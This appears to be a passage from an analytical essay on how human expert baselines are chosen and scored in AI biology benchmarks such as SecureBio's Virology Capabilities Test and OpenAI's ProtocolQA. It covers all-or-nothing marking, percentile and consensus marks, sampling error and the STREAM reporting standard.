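One mistake on a question probably makes others on the same question more likely. For example, a virologist who misunderstands why the cells died will probably misjudge several statements about it. In the extreme case, a test taker would know the answer to some questions completely and flip a coin for every statement in the rest. Scores of 22.1% and 43.8% would then correspond to about 60% and 71% of statements correct. Both percentages are much lower than in the first model, but the gap between them is still only 11 points.

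The scoring rule can decide who wins when one test taker's mistakes are concentrated in fewer questions than another's. For example, a specialist might take a test of ten questions with six statements each, answer five questions perfectly and get half the statements right in the other five. An AI might answer two perfectly and make one mistake in each of the other eight. The AI wins by 52 to 45 if each correct statement earns a point, but the specialist wins by 5 to 2 if only perfect answers count.

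| | Statements correct | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 of 10 |
| AI | 52 of 60 (87%) | 2 of 10 |

The AI scores higher if the testers count correct statements, but the specialist scores much higher if they count questions answered fully correctly. Both results are valid, because the specialist gives better answers to half the problems while the AI is nearly right on all of them.

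The main argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that it leaves little room for guessing. Random guesses on six true-or-false statements will all be right only 1.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a single question with four options and one correct answer. All-or-nothing scoring also suits problems in which one bad piece of advice ruins the experiment, since three good suggestions may not be worth much if a fourth kills the cells.

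In other cases, partly correct advice is valuable, because a researcher can try the suggestions one at a time. The rule also makes the score very sensitive to disputed statements, since an expert who reasonably disagrees with the answer key about one of a question's six statements loses all credit for the question. If good virologists agreed with the key on that statement only half the time, they would average 50% on the question even if they got every other statement right.

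Testers can publish a measure of partial credit alongside the strict score. Zhang and colleagues used edit distance, the number of statements one would have to add to or remove from an answer to make it correct. The specialist in the example above would average an edit distance of 1.5, and the AI 0.8. With both measures for each expert, readers could see whether the AI knew more or just had its mistakes spread differently across answers.

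All-or-nothing scoring also affects how fast progress appears. In the model with six statements, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds about 1.7 points to the score at the experts' level and about 3 points at o3's. If an AI's accuracy rose at a constant rate, its score would rise faster and faster as it moved further above the experts' level. A forecaster who extended a straight line through its early scores would predict too late a date for reaching a high threshold.

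Changing the format can matter more than changing the marking. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA into questions that require a short written answer. The 19 scientists who took the written version had a median score of 42%, compared with about 79% for the experts who took the multiple-choice version. The two groups were different people, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. AI scores fell as well. o1-preview had matched the experts on the multiple-choice version by September 2024. On the written version, GPT-5.5 scored 37.3%, still below the median scientist, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the median with 43.5% in July 2026. The change of format delayed the milestone by almost two years, although both versions were built on the same laboratory procedures.

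### Why one virology baseline is 40% and another 22.1%

Scoring is also the most likely reason for the gap between the 40% human baseline that OpenAI reported in August 2025 and SecureBio's 22.1%. OpenAI's later documents still describe a set of 350 questions but use SecureBio's baseline.

| Document | Questions | Marking | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, VCT (April 2025) | 322 | All-or-nothing | 22.1% |
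| OpenAI, deep research (February 2025) | 350 | One answer per question | "Average human", no figure in the text |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | 350 | Not stated | 40% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 350 | Not stated | 22.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 350 | All-or-nothing | 22.1% |

The 28 extra questions can't explain the difference. An average of 22.1% on 322 questions is about 71 correct answers. Even if the larger set contained the whole VCT and the experts got all 28 extra questions right, they would score 99 out of 350, or 28%.

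The marking could explain it. In February 2025, OpenAI asked models to choose a single answer to each question. Its best version of deep research scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o, so GPT-4o must have scored about 41%. OpenAI also reports that every model scored above the average human. That puts the human baseline at the time below about 41%, which fits the 40% OpenAI gave in August.

One would also expect a gap of this size if the same people, with the same knowledge of virology, were scored under the two rules. A person who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time, given six statements of which exactly one is true, will judge all six correctly 22.5% of the time. If they only have to choose the true statement, and pick at random among those that seem true to them, they will be right about 47% of the time.

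This makes a strong case that the 40% comes from single-answer marking, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The August document doesn't explain who the people were, how many took part or how OpenAI marked their answers. It lists clearer descriptions of expert baselines among the improvements OpenAI made after outside reviewers examined its methods. It also says that OpenAI replaced an out-of-date virology test with the latest version and ran the final 322-question VCT. Wallace and colleagues call the VCT "an updated version of the same evaluation", so the 40% probably comes from an older version.

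The change makes it easy to misread OpenAI's results over time. Deep research scored 62% in February 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% in July 2026, both on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, but the later model was marked under a much harder rule. The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models became worse at virology.

Mixing up the baselines can also reverse the answer to a forecasting question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the VCT, well above the experts' average under the same marking rule. Compared with the 40% baseline, it would seem to have scored below the average human.

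## Average expert, best expert, best team or consensus

Even if everyone agrees on the virologists, the questions and the marking, someone still has to choose which human score the AI must reach. On the VCT, this choice can move the milestone's date by about two years.

### From the median expert to the best one

SecureBio tested 36 experts, and a model's percentile is the share of them it outscored on their own questions. A model in the 75th percentile outscored 27 experts, and one in the 94th outscored 34. The table lists the first model known to have reached each level. The percentiles for Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 come from AI Frontiers, and the rest come from SecureBio.

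| Experts outscored | First model | Model released | Score published |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half (19 or more) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 24 | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| 75% (27) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised version | October 2024 | April 2025 |
| 81% (29) | o1, with 32 | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| 94% (34) | o3 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| All 36 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | By April 2026 |

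In April 2025 only two experts still did as well as the best model, and within a year a model had outscored them too.

The 81% row may surprise readers of SecureBio's announcement, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 81st percentile. OpenAI's o1, released about three months before Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already reached the 89th percentile.

The first row is also somewhat uncertain. Cai names GPT-4o as the model that matched the median virologist, while SecureBio names Gemini 1.5 Pro as the first to beat the median. The percentiles mostly reconcile the two accounts. GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts (19 of 36), which put it almost exactly at the median. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out three months earlier and outscored 67%. However, Google and OpenAI both updated these models during 2024 without renaming them. SecureBio specifies which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it tested but not which version of Gemini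 1.5 Pro. If SecureBio tested a later update of Gemini, the median expert may have stayed ahead of AI models until OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, or later.

The choice between the last two columns matters as much as the choice of statistic. The first four rows are spread over 14 months by release date, but all four would have resolved in April 2025 by published evidence. Judged by published evidence, someone who correctly predicted that AI would pass the median expert well before it passed nine-tenths of experts would have lost a bet on it.

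*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, another announcement by the makers of the test, cites this delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release. Testers have since eliminated most of the delay. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI gave it to selected organisations on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI published the VCT score on July 9. For a model like this, a question could resolve on the date of testing, release or publication, but these dates are now weeks apart rather than a year.

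### What counts as the 80th percentile

A high percentile is a compromise between the median and the best expert. It sets a demanding standard that doesn't depend entirely on one outstanding person. OpenAI now uses the 80th percentile for its set of virology questions. Its baseline of 31% is rounded up from a score in SecureBio's preprint, where the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%.

A model can pass OpenAI's 31% mark but fail a threshold based on SecureBio's percentiles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole VCT, but it outscored only 75% of the experts on their own questions, so it would fail a rule that requires outscoring 80% of them.

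The two results are compatible because experts answered different questions. In a group of 36, the 78th percentile means that about 28 people scored 30.8% or less. Claude scored 33.6% on the whole test but outscored only 27 people. At least one expert therefore seems to have matched or beaten Claude on a specialised set of questions with a score below 33.6%. That set was presumably harder than average, at least for Claude.

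A claim that an AI is "above every expert" is just as ambiguous unless it states which questions the AI's score covers.

Published figures can be mislabeled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a programming model released in February, calls 22.1% the median expert's score. In July OpenAI correctly called the same figure the mean. The median could be lower, since a few high scores can pull up the mean. A question that asks only whether AI has passed "the median expert baseline" might therefore be resolved using the mean.

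### The best of five teams

The forecast that linked the VCT to the risk of an epidemic used a much higher baseline than the average expert. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change in 13 scenarios for AI capabilities. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

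According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. About 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the best of five teams on the VCT | 1.5% | 0.7% |
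| AI gives non-experts several practical abilities at once | 2.3% | 3% |

The institute describes the two groups' results as similar, which is truer of the last row than of the VCT row. The experts' estimate rose fivefold if AI matched the best team, while the superforecasters' less than doubled. Superforecasters seem to have been less impressed by a test score than by evidence of what untrained people could do with AI. The 1.5% that people usually quote is the estimate of the experts, who took the test score more seriously.

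Both groups thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around their safety rules and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, most participants did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030. Because the risk would be higher if AI reached that level, the researchers worked with SecureBio to measure how well such teams actually did. They found that o3 had already matched the best of the five teams by April 2025.

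The institute's summary reports this result but not the size of the teams, the time they had or their scores. A forecaster would need all three to reuse the baseline. The wording also varies. The risk question is about an AI that matches the best team, while the timing question is about one that outperforms it, so a tie would satisfy only the risk question.

The participants may have badly underestimated AI, but they also had to guess how well the virologists would do, because the researchers measured the teams only after collecting the forecasts. Suppose that a forecaster in late 2024 expected the best team to score 95%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was then at 33.6%, and the best AI score later rose by about ten points a year. A forecaster who predicted that pace correctly would have expected AI to match the best team around the end of 2030, and the error in that date would have come entirely from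 overestimating the virologists.

This kind of mistake is quite plausible. Even SecureBio, which had more experience with the test than anyone, expected individual experts to do better than they did. People who remember school exams probably expect a top team of specialists to get most of the questions right.

The same uncertainty affects the 1.5%. Taken literally, the condition has been met, so the median expert's forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But the participants had to imagine the team's score when they estimated that risk. If they pictured a team that solved nearly every problem, they were estimating the risk from an AI far better than o3. Some might have chosen a lower figure if they had known the real score.

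The scenario also implied faster AI progress, because participants had to suppose that AI had reached the mark by the first quarter of 2026, years before most of them expected it. Someone who accepted that premise would also expect AI to be better at many other things by 2028. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore reflect faster progress in general rather than the danger of good troubleshooting advice. Forecasters also responded to other evidence in a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, where most slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

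The team is still a reasonable baseline. A serious laboratory project would normally involve several people, and an AI that can replace their combined advice is more useful than one that can replace a single average virologist. But the 1.5% risk estimate applies only to AI matching the team. AI had passed the median virologist in 2024, and nobody in the study gave a risk estimate for that event in the VCT scenario.

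### Why several experts can beat one

Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three judges are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The majority is right 68% of the time, although each judge is right only 60% of the time. With 19 such judges, the majority is right 81% of the time. Voting makes things worse if each judge is usually wrong. If five judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

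On multiple-choice questions, a group can do better than its members even when each of them is wrong more often than right, because people who don't know the answer may choose different wrong ones. If five experts each have a 40% chance of picking the right option out of four, spread their mistakes evenly over the other three, and break ties at random, their most common answer is right about 51% of the time.

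All-or-nothing marking makes the possible gain from voting much larger. In the earlier model of the VCT, an average expert judges 78% of statements correctly and gets full credit on 22.5% of questions with six statements. If several such experts voted independently on each statement, the group's score would rise quickly.

| Experts voting | Statements correct | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|
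| 1 | 78% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 93% | 63% |

On these assumptions, three average virologists would score slightly higher than o3's 43.8%, and five would beat the 57.8% that GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026. AI would have passed the best individual expert but not a committee of five average ones.

The real teams probably did less well than the model suggests, because o3 matched the best of them. One likely reason is that virologists read the same papers and learn from the same kinds of supervisors, so when one is wrong about why a culture failed, colleagues may be wrong in the same way. If all five always made identical mistakes, the group would score no better than one person.

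Specialisation is another obstacle. The 78% describes experts who answer questions in their own area, but the five members of a team can't all specialise in every area. Suppose one specialist judges 78% of statements correctly and four colleagues from other fields guess. A majority vote would then do much worse than the specialist alone, judging about 60% of statements correctly and getting only 5% of questions fully correct.

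Discussion can help where a simple vote would hurt, because it allows a team to let the specialist decide, provided the others recognise who knows the answer. If five people each had an independent 22.1% chance of getting a question fully right, and the team always recognised a correct answer when somebody proposed one, the team would score about 71%. But discussion can also lead a team to follow a confident colleague who is wrong.

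A "team baseline" from people who worked together can therefore be quite different from a "consensus baseline" from answers that testers combined afterwards, even with the same people. Using the best score from five teams gives the humans a second advantage, since adding a sixth team could only have raised that score or left it unchanged.

### Consensus and percentile marks at OpenAI

OpenAI uses several of these statistics in its tests. For the consensus baseline on a multiple-choice test, it takes the most common expert answer to each question and scores those answers as if one person had given them, so the experts don't need to meet.

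The marks in the table come from OpenAI's 2025 document on gpt-oss. The last two columns compare these marks with the results of the best models OpenAI assessed in that document and in its July 2026 document.

| Test | Lower mark | Higher mark | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written version | Median, 42% | Consensus, 54% | Below both | Between them |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile, 63% | Consensus, 80% | Between them | Above both if refusals count as correct |
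| TroubleshootingBench | None given | 80th percentile, 36.4% | Below | Above |

OpenAI developed the tacit knowledge test with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover things that people usually learn by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. In August 2025, every model in OpenAI's comparison outscored the 80th-percentile expert, but none reached the consensus score. A company could accurately have reported either that its AI was better than four-fifths of the experts or that it was still worse than the experts.

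Refusals make the later results harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% on this test, just above the 80th-percentile expert. If refusals and evasive answers counted as correct, it would have scored 83.8%, above the consensus. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or evaded 30% of the questions. Counting all of those as correct adds 30 points to its score, more than the 17-point gap between the 80th-percentile expert and the consensus.

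OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. This is reasonable for a safety decision, because someone might find a way around the refusals. It is too generous for a forecasting question about what models know, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Refusals are less likely to confuse the results on ProtocolQA, but the date when AI passed the median is uncertain. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 47 of 108 questions correctly (43.5%). The median is about 45 correct answers and the consensus about 58, so by this measure AI had only just passed the typical scientist and was still about 11 questions short of the group's consensus.

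Secondary accounts give GPT-5.3-Codex a score of 43.8%, only about two questions above the median, which would move the date back to February 2026. OpenAI's document on that model contradicts this by putting all models below both the consensus and the median. The same sentence appeared in August 2025, so OpenAI may have copied it without updating it. But GPT-5.5 scored only 37.3% two months after GPT-5.3-Codex, which makes 43.8% look rather high. The safest conclusion is that AI passed the median by July 2026 and may have done so in February.

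OpenAI also changed its description of the higher mark, 54%. It called this the consensus baseline in August 2025 and February 2026, but by July 2026 described it as the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The two scores could happen to be equal, but they were 17 points apart on the tacit knowledge test, so one of the labels for ProtocolQA may well be wrong.

The new label would make sense for a test with written answers. Experts can express the same idea in many ways, so someone has to decide which answers agree before counting the most common one. A percentile doesn't require this step, and OpenAI has used one from the start for TroubleshootingBench, which also asks for written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scores below 54%, so it falls short under either label. A model that reached 54% would match the pooled answers of 19 scientists under the old label, but roughly the fourth-best of those scientists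 under the new one.

Models went from scoring below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench to scoring above it in less than a year. All the models in the August 2025 comparison scored below the baseline of 36.4%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% and GPT-5.5 scored higher still. The baseline comes from 12 people, so only two or three of them can have scored above it. The median expert score is probably well below 36.4%, but without it nobody can tell whether the 2025 models were already better than the typical expert.

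AI Frontiers objects to high baselines because some experts who could do serious harm would fall short of them. The same objection applies to these marks. About four-fifths of the experts in a baseline score no higher than the 80th percentile, and on the tacit knowledge test the consensus is 17 points above that. If a company waited for its AI to reach the consensus before adding safeguards, it would be assuming that an adviser as good as most of those PhD scientists is harmless.

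The argument for a higher mark is that test scores probably exaggerate how much help a model gives in practice. An AI that matches the median expert on short written questions may still give worse advice in a laboratory than that expert would, and a higher mark leaves a margin for this. OpenAI also does not wait for a model to pass every mark before applying safeguards. It applied its biology safeguards to the whole GPT-5.6 family as a precaution, even though Sol was still below the mark on ProtocolQA.

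### When the answer key comes from experts

The VCT's answer key is a consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio suspects that models match it well because they have learned from many specialists. If so, comparing one expert with an AI is somewhat like comparing one person's judgment with the combined judgment of many.

The study by Williams and colleagues offers some support for the idea that models are good at recovering what experts agree on. Such models should perform more like a group than like an individual, and o3 did match the best team while outscoring nearly every individual. But o3 would also be likely to get this result if it simply had more knowledge of virology. Researchers could separate the explanations by looking at questions where the official answer turned out to be wrong. A model that mainly predicts the consensus should repeat the experts' mistake more often than one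 that understands the biology.

Scores on rarer knowledge suggest that the wisdom of the crowd isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert who took SecureBio's World-Class Bio, and it could hardly have done so by averaging the opinions of hundreds of people, because the test's questions are so niche. It may have found the answers in a few obscure papers or worked them out.

The few cases in which models consistently disagree with the answer key are hard to interpret. If several models give the same answer, the key may be wrong, but the models may also share a mistake because they learned from much the same text, as virologists from the same tradition can. Agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent.

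Mistakes in the answer key limit how high a good test taker can score. Suppose that 98% of the official judgements about individual statements are correct. Someone who knew the truth about every statement would then agree with the key on all six statements of a question only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). Someone who perfectly predicted the virologists' opinions, including the mistaken ones, would score 100% and rank higher, even if they knew less virology.

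Errors in the answer key probably don't matter much at current scores. About 9% of the official judgements would have to be wrong for a perfect test taker to score only 57.8%, as GPT-6 Astra did. That seems like a lot for questions that went through double-blind review, although nobody has independently measured the real error rate. Most of the questions GPT-6 Astra missed are therefore more likely to reflect the model's mistakes than errors in the key. Errors in the key will matter more as scores rise, because disputed answers will make up a growing share of the questions marked wrong.

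Errors in the answer key matter more for human baselines, because a virologist who rightly rejects the usual advice on one statement gets no credit for the question. If this happens often, the expert average underestimates what experts know, and an AI that has learned the usual advice exceeds that average too early. A consensus baseline would reduce this effect, because the group would usually outvote the dissenter, but it would also hide cases where the dissenter was right.

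Testers could ask a new panel to compare the official answer with the AI's, without revealing which is which. That would catch careless mistakes and ambiguous wording, but not a mistake that most virologists share, since the new panel would probably share it too. Repeating the experiment would show which answer is right, but would be far too expensive for hundreds of questions.

Other tests avoid the problem by taking their answers from measurements. In OpenAI's protein-binding test, the correct choice is the protein that bound to its target in the laboratory, so a model can be right even if every expert would have chosen differently. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an AI agent tries to rebuild a published biology tool from the paper that describes it. The score is the share of the original tool's performance that the rebuilt version recovers. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% on average.

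These tests can still measure progress after AI has surpassed the people who would otherwise write the answers. They are less useful for deciding when AI has matched an expert, because that also requires a human score. For example, OpenAI's threshold for the protein-binding test comes partly from its survey of experts, so their opinions help determine the passing score instead of the correct answers.

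## How many experts are tested, and what a criterion must state

OpenAI's o3 outscored 34 of the 36 virologists who took the VCT, or 94%. The figure would probably have been a little different with 36 other virologists, and it would also have changed with different questions. Every human baseline has both sources of chance error, because testers sample people from a profession and questions from all those they could have asked.

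### The sample of people

If o3 could outscore 81.3% of all virologists, it would outscore 34 or more of a random group of 36 only about 2.5% of the time. If it could outscore 99.3%, it would outscore 34 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The range between those two shares is the exact 95% confidence interval, and any share within it is reasonably consistent with outscoring 34 of 36.

| Model | Experts outscored | Observed share | 95% interval |
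|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 of 36 | 53% | 35% to 70% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 of 36 | 67% | 49% to 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27 of 36 | 75% | 58% to 88% |
| o3 | 34 of 36 | 94% | 81% to 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 36 | 100% | 90% to 100% |

GPT-5.5 outscored everyone tested, but one in ten virologists could still be better than it. The interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro includes 50%, so the data don't quite establish that it was better than the median virologist in the profession. It did beat the median of the 36 people tested. A forecasting question about only those 36 is easier to settle because there is no sampling error from the choice of people, but the answer is less informative about virologists in general.

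Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 were compared with the same 36 people, and o3 outscored seven more of them, so the overlap between the models' intervals doesn't mean they might be equally good. The calculation also applies only to a random sample, so it can't correct for any bias in who agreed to take SecureBio's test.

### The sample of questions

If a test taker answers a share *p* of *m* questions correctly, the standard error of the score, or its typical chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). For o3, which scored 43.8% on 322 questions, this is about 2.8 points, so the 95% interval extends roughly five points either way. Shorter tests have wider margins. On the 107 questions of VCT-V2 that Reflection AI used, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of about nine points either way.

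The experts' individual scores are much less certain, because each expert answered only a matched subset of the questions. Even 36 virologists with the same skill, each with a 22.1% chance of getting any question fully right, would probably get different scores by chance.

| Questions per expert | Standard error of one expert's score | Average score of the best of the 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 points | 52% |
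| 40 | 7 points | 37% |
| 160 | 3 points | 29% |

If 36 equally skilled virologists each answered ten questions, the top scorer would seem more than twice as good as the average. Real virologists differ in skill, so a real top score reflects both skill and luck. The top scorer would usually score lower on a fresh set of questions.

Luck of this kind makes it harder for an AI to beat every expert. If o3 and an expert of average skill each answered ten questions, the expert would outscore o3 about 10% of the time and tie about 11% of the time. Among 36 such experts, three or four would outscore o3 by chance. The two virologists who did at least as well as o3 may therefore have been better than the model, or they may have been lucky. Testers could find out by retesting the highest scorers. Luck affects the group's average much less, since lucky and unlucky scores mostly cancel out.

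Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, measured both kinds of error in a study of detective puzzles. They had five computer science students solve 11 cases from a tabletop game, with 37 questions in all. GPT-5 scored higher than all five. The researchers assumed that human scores follow a bell curve and estimated that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile. They then randomly resampled people, questions and model runs from their data many times to see how much the estimate varied.

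| What they redrew | GPT-5's percentile | GPT-4.1's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 93 to 100 | 1 to 82 |
| Questions only | 90 to 100 | 34 to 71 |
| Model runs only | 96 to 98 | 45 to 61 |
| All three | 86 to 100 | 0 to 91 |

They cautiously conclude that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. Five people were too few to conclude almost anything about GPT-4.1, whose performance was average. Even the GPT-5 result depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, which five scores are far too few to check. GPT-5 beat all five people, but counting wins alone gives an interval that starts at the 48th percentile.

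Asking each participant more questions doesn't make up for testing too few people. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies of how much AI helps novices for having "extremely small sample sizes", such as eight to ten participants. Their own study had ten novices work on the question-and-answer tests over two months. Having more answers from each person makes their score more reliable, but ten people may still be unlike novices in general.

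### Why the best score rises with the size of the group

Suppose testers draw *n* experts at random from a profession and then draw one more. Each of the *n* + 1 experts is equally likely to be the best, so the last one drawn beats all of the first *n* with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The best of *n* experts is therefore, on average, better than *n*/(*n* + 1) of the profession.

A randomly chosen expert has a 0.95 chance of scoring below the profession's 95th percentile. The chance that *n* such experts all do is 0.95ⁿ, so the best of them scores above that percentile with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The table's last column gives the average best score for a hypothetical profession in which scores follow a bell curve with an average of 22% and a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

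| Experts tested | Average percentile of the best | Chance that the best is above the 95th percentile | Average best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 83rd | 23% | 34% |
| 12 | 92nd | 46% | 38% |
| 30 | 97th | 79% | 42% |
| 100 | 99th | 99% | 47% |

The profession is the same in every row, but the score to beat rises by almost 20 points from the first row to the last. At AI's recent pace of about ten points a year on the VCT, testing 30 experts instead of five would delay a "best expert" milestone by most of a year. A developer that recruited very few experts could announce sooner that its model had beaten the top one.

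The same arithmetic applies to the epidemic forecast, where the baseline was the best of five teams. The best of five is on average at the 83rd percentile of similar teams, but the 95% range runs from the 48th percentile to above the 99th. The team that o3 matched could therefore have been exceptional or roughly average.

Some testers take the best expert score separately for each task. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing and interpreting research experiments, has at least two experts attempt every task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. This can produce an overall mark that no individual reached. If one expert scores 80 and 40 on two tasks and another scores 40 and 80, both average 60, but the baseline is 80. The best of two attempts falls on average at the 67th percentile of expert attempts, and the best of three at the 75th, so the baseline is harder to match on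 tasks that more experts tried.

A median or an 80th percentile doesn't rise this way as the group grows, but in a small group it can be far from the value for the whole profession. OpenAI's mark on TroubleshootingBench, the 80th percentile of 12 experts, is close to the third-best score. The third-best of 12 random experts has a 95% chance of falling between the 52nd and the 95th percentile of the profession. A model that passes this mark may therefore outscore nearly all such experts or only slightly more than half.

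### What the STREAM standard requires

Readers can calculate such margins only if the developer publishes the number of experts. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before setting out the 28 criteria in STREAM, their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. A developer can earn full credit, half credit or none for each criterion. Five of the criteria concern baselines.

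| Subject | For partial credit | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number, qualifications and fields of expertise | Method of recruitment and any likely bias, such as taking everyone from one research group |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics | Margin of error, reason for the choice of statistic, and differences between the human and AI versions of the test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives for good work and the time people actually spent on a typical question |
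| Reason for having no baseline | Why a human comparison is infeasible or uninformative | Supporting details, such as a rough cost |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another reference point, such as a stronger model's score or a survey of experts | Why the substitute is valid and what remains uncertain about it |

The information has to appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the experts and published the details. If OpenAI uses SecureBio's baseline, for example, it earns no credit for details that appear only in SecureBio's paper.

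McCaslin and colleagues count a human comparison as uninformative if weaker models already score far above the experts. Developers may soon give this reason for omitting the comparison on several biology tests. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison exceeded the expert median of 31%. Comparing a new model with earlier models instead carries a risk that McCaslin and colleagues call "ratcheting". If each developer shows only that its model is no more capable than the last one, nobody may notice when the whole group reaches a dangerous level.

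STREAM sets no minimum number of experts. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that testers calculate the sample they need in advance, but they grade only how well a developer describes its tests. A developer could therefore earn full credit for a thoroughly described baseline of three people. Their example of good reporting uses an invented baseline of 15 experts, with an average score of 62% and a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model would have to score well outside that 20-point range for anyone to be confident that it differed from the average expert.

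### How three model reports compared with the standard

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. The three researchers who graded them had also helped to write STREAM. They discussed every grade as a group and sent their findings to the companies for comment.

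Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. None of the companies met the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk. For any single test mentioned in the study's summary, OpenAI met at most 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic at most 11 of 23 and Google at most 5 of 19.

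OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reported results on the virology test, but none gave both a human score and a confidence interval for its models. A reader of any one report therefore couldn't tell whether the difference between model and expert was larger than chance would explain. OpenAI and Anthropic left out the confidence interval, and Google left out the human score.

The researchers added published expert scores to Google's results on six tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favoured the model, however, because Google had used the easier single-answer version of the test, while the only available human score came from the all-or-nothing version. The easier version can also hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% with single answers, but under all-or-nothing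 scoring SecureBio found that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

Incomplete reporting is common for AI tests of every kind. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from 635 benchmarks. For the median benchmark, the available documentation covered 10.7% of the items on the study's list. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers cannot check it against another. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

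Developers have rarely adopted standards that require new paperwork, so Ghosh and colleagues doubt that more forms will solve the problem and instead collect information automatically from existing sources. That works for a model's settings or a benchmark's size, but software can't recover how many virologists took a test if nobody recorded the number.

### The case for small baselines

Larger baselines cost money. For ABC-Bench, which tests biology and programming skills together, Liu and colleagues wanted people with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years of Python programming. They checked résumés, allowed up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each task finished. After 175 hours of expert work, they had nine to 13 usable results per task. The experts' averages ranged from 20% to 33%, with margins of seven to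 12 points.

Specialists are also scarce. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities in general, calls for a large sample of people who do the same tasks under the same conditions as the AI. Its target group is adults with at least an upper secondary education, who number in the hundreds of millions. Testers can't recruit virologists on that scale, let alone the few specialists who could take a test like World-Class Bio.

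Secrecy is another obstacle. Developers keep many questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and each extra participant could leak them. Some questions also cover sensitive knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a valid reason for having no baseline with an invented test that falls under export controls, for which approval to recruit people would take six to 12 months.

For some purposes, a baseline of a dozen experts can be enough if the gap between AI and experts is large. GPT-6 Astra beat the average expert on the VCT by almost 36 points. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 12 experts would have a margin of error of only about ten points. A larger sample therefore wouldn't change the conclusion that the model beats the average expert.

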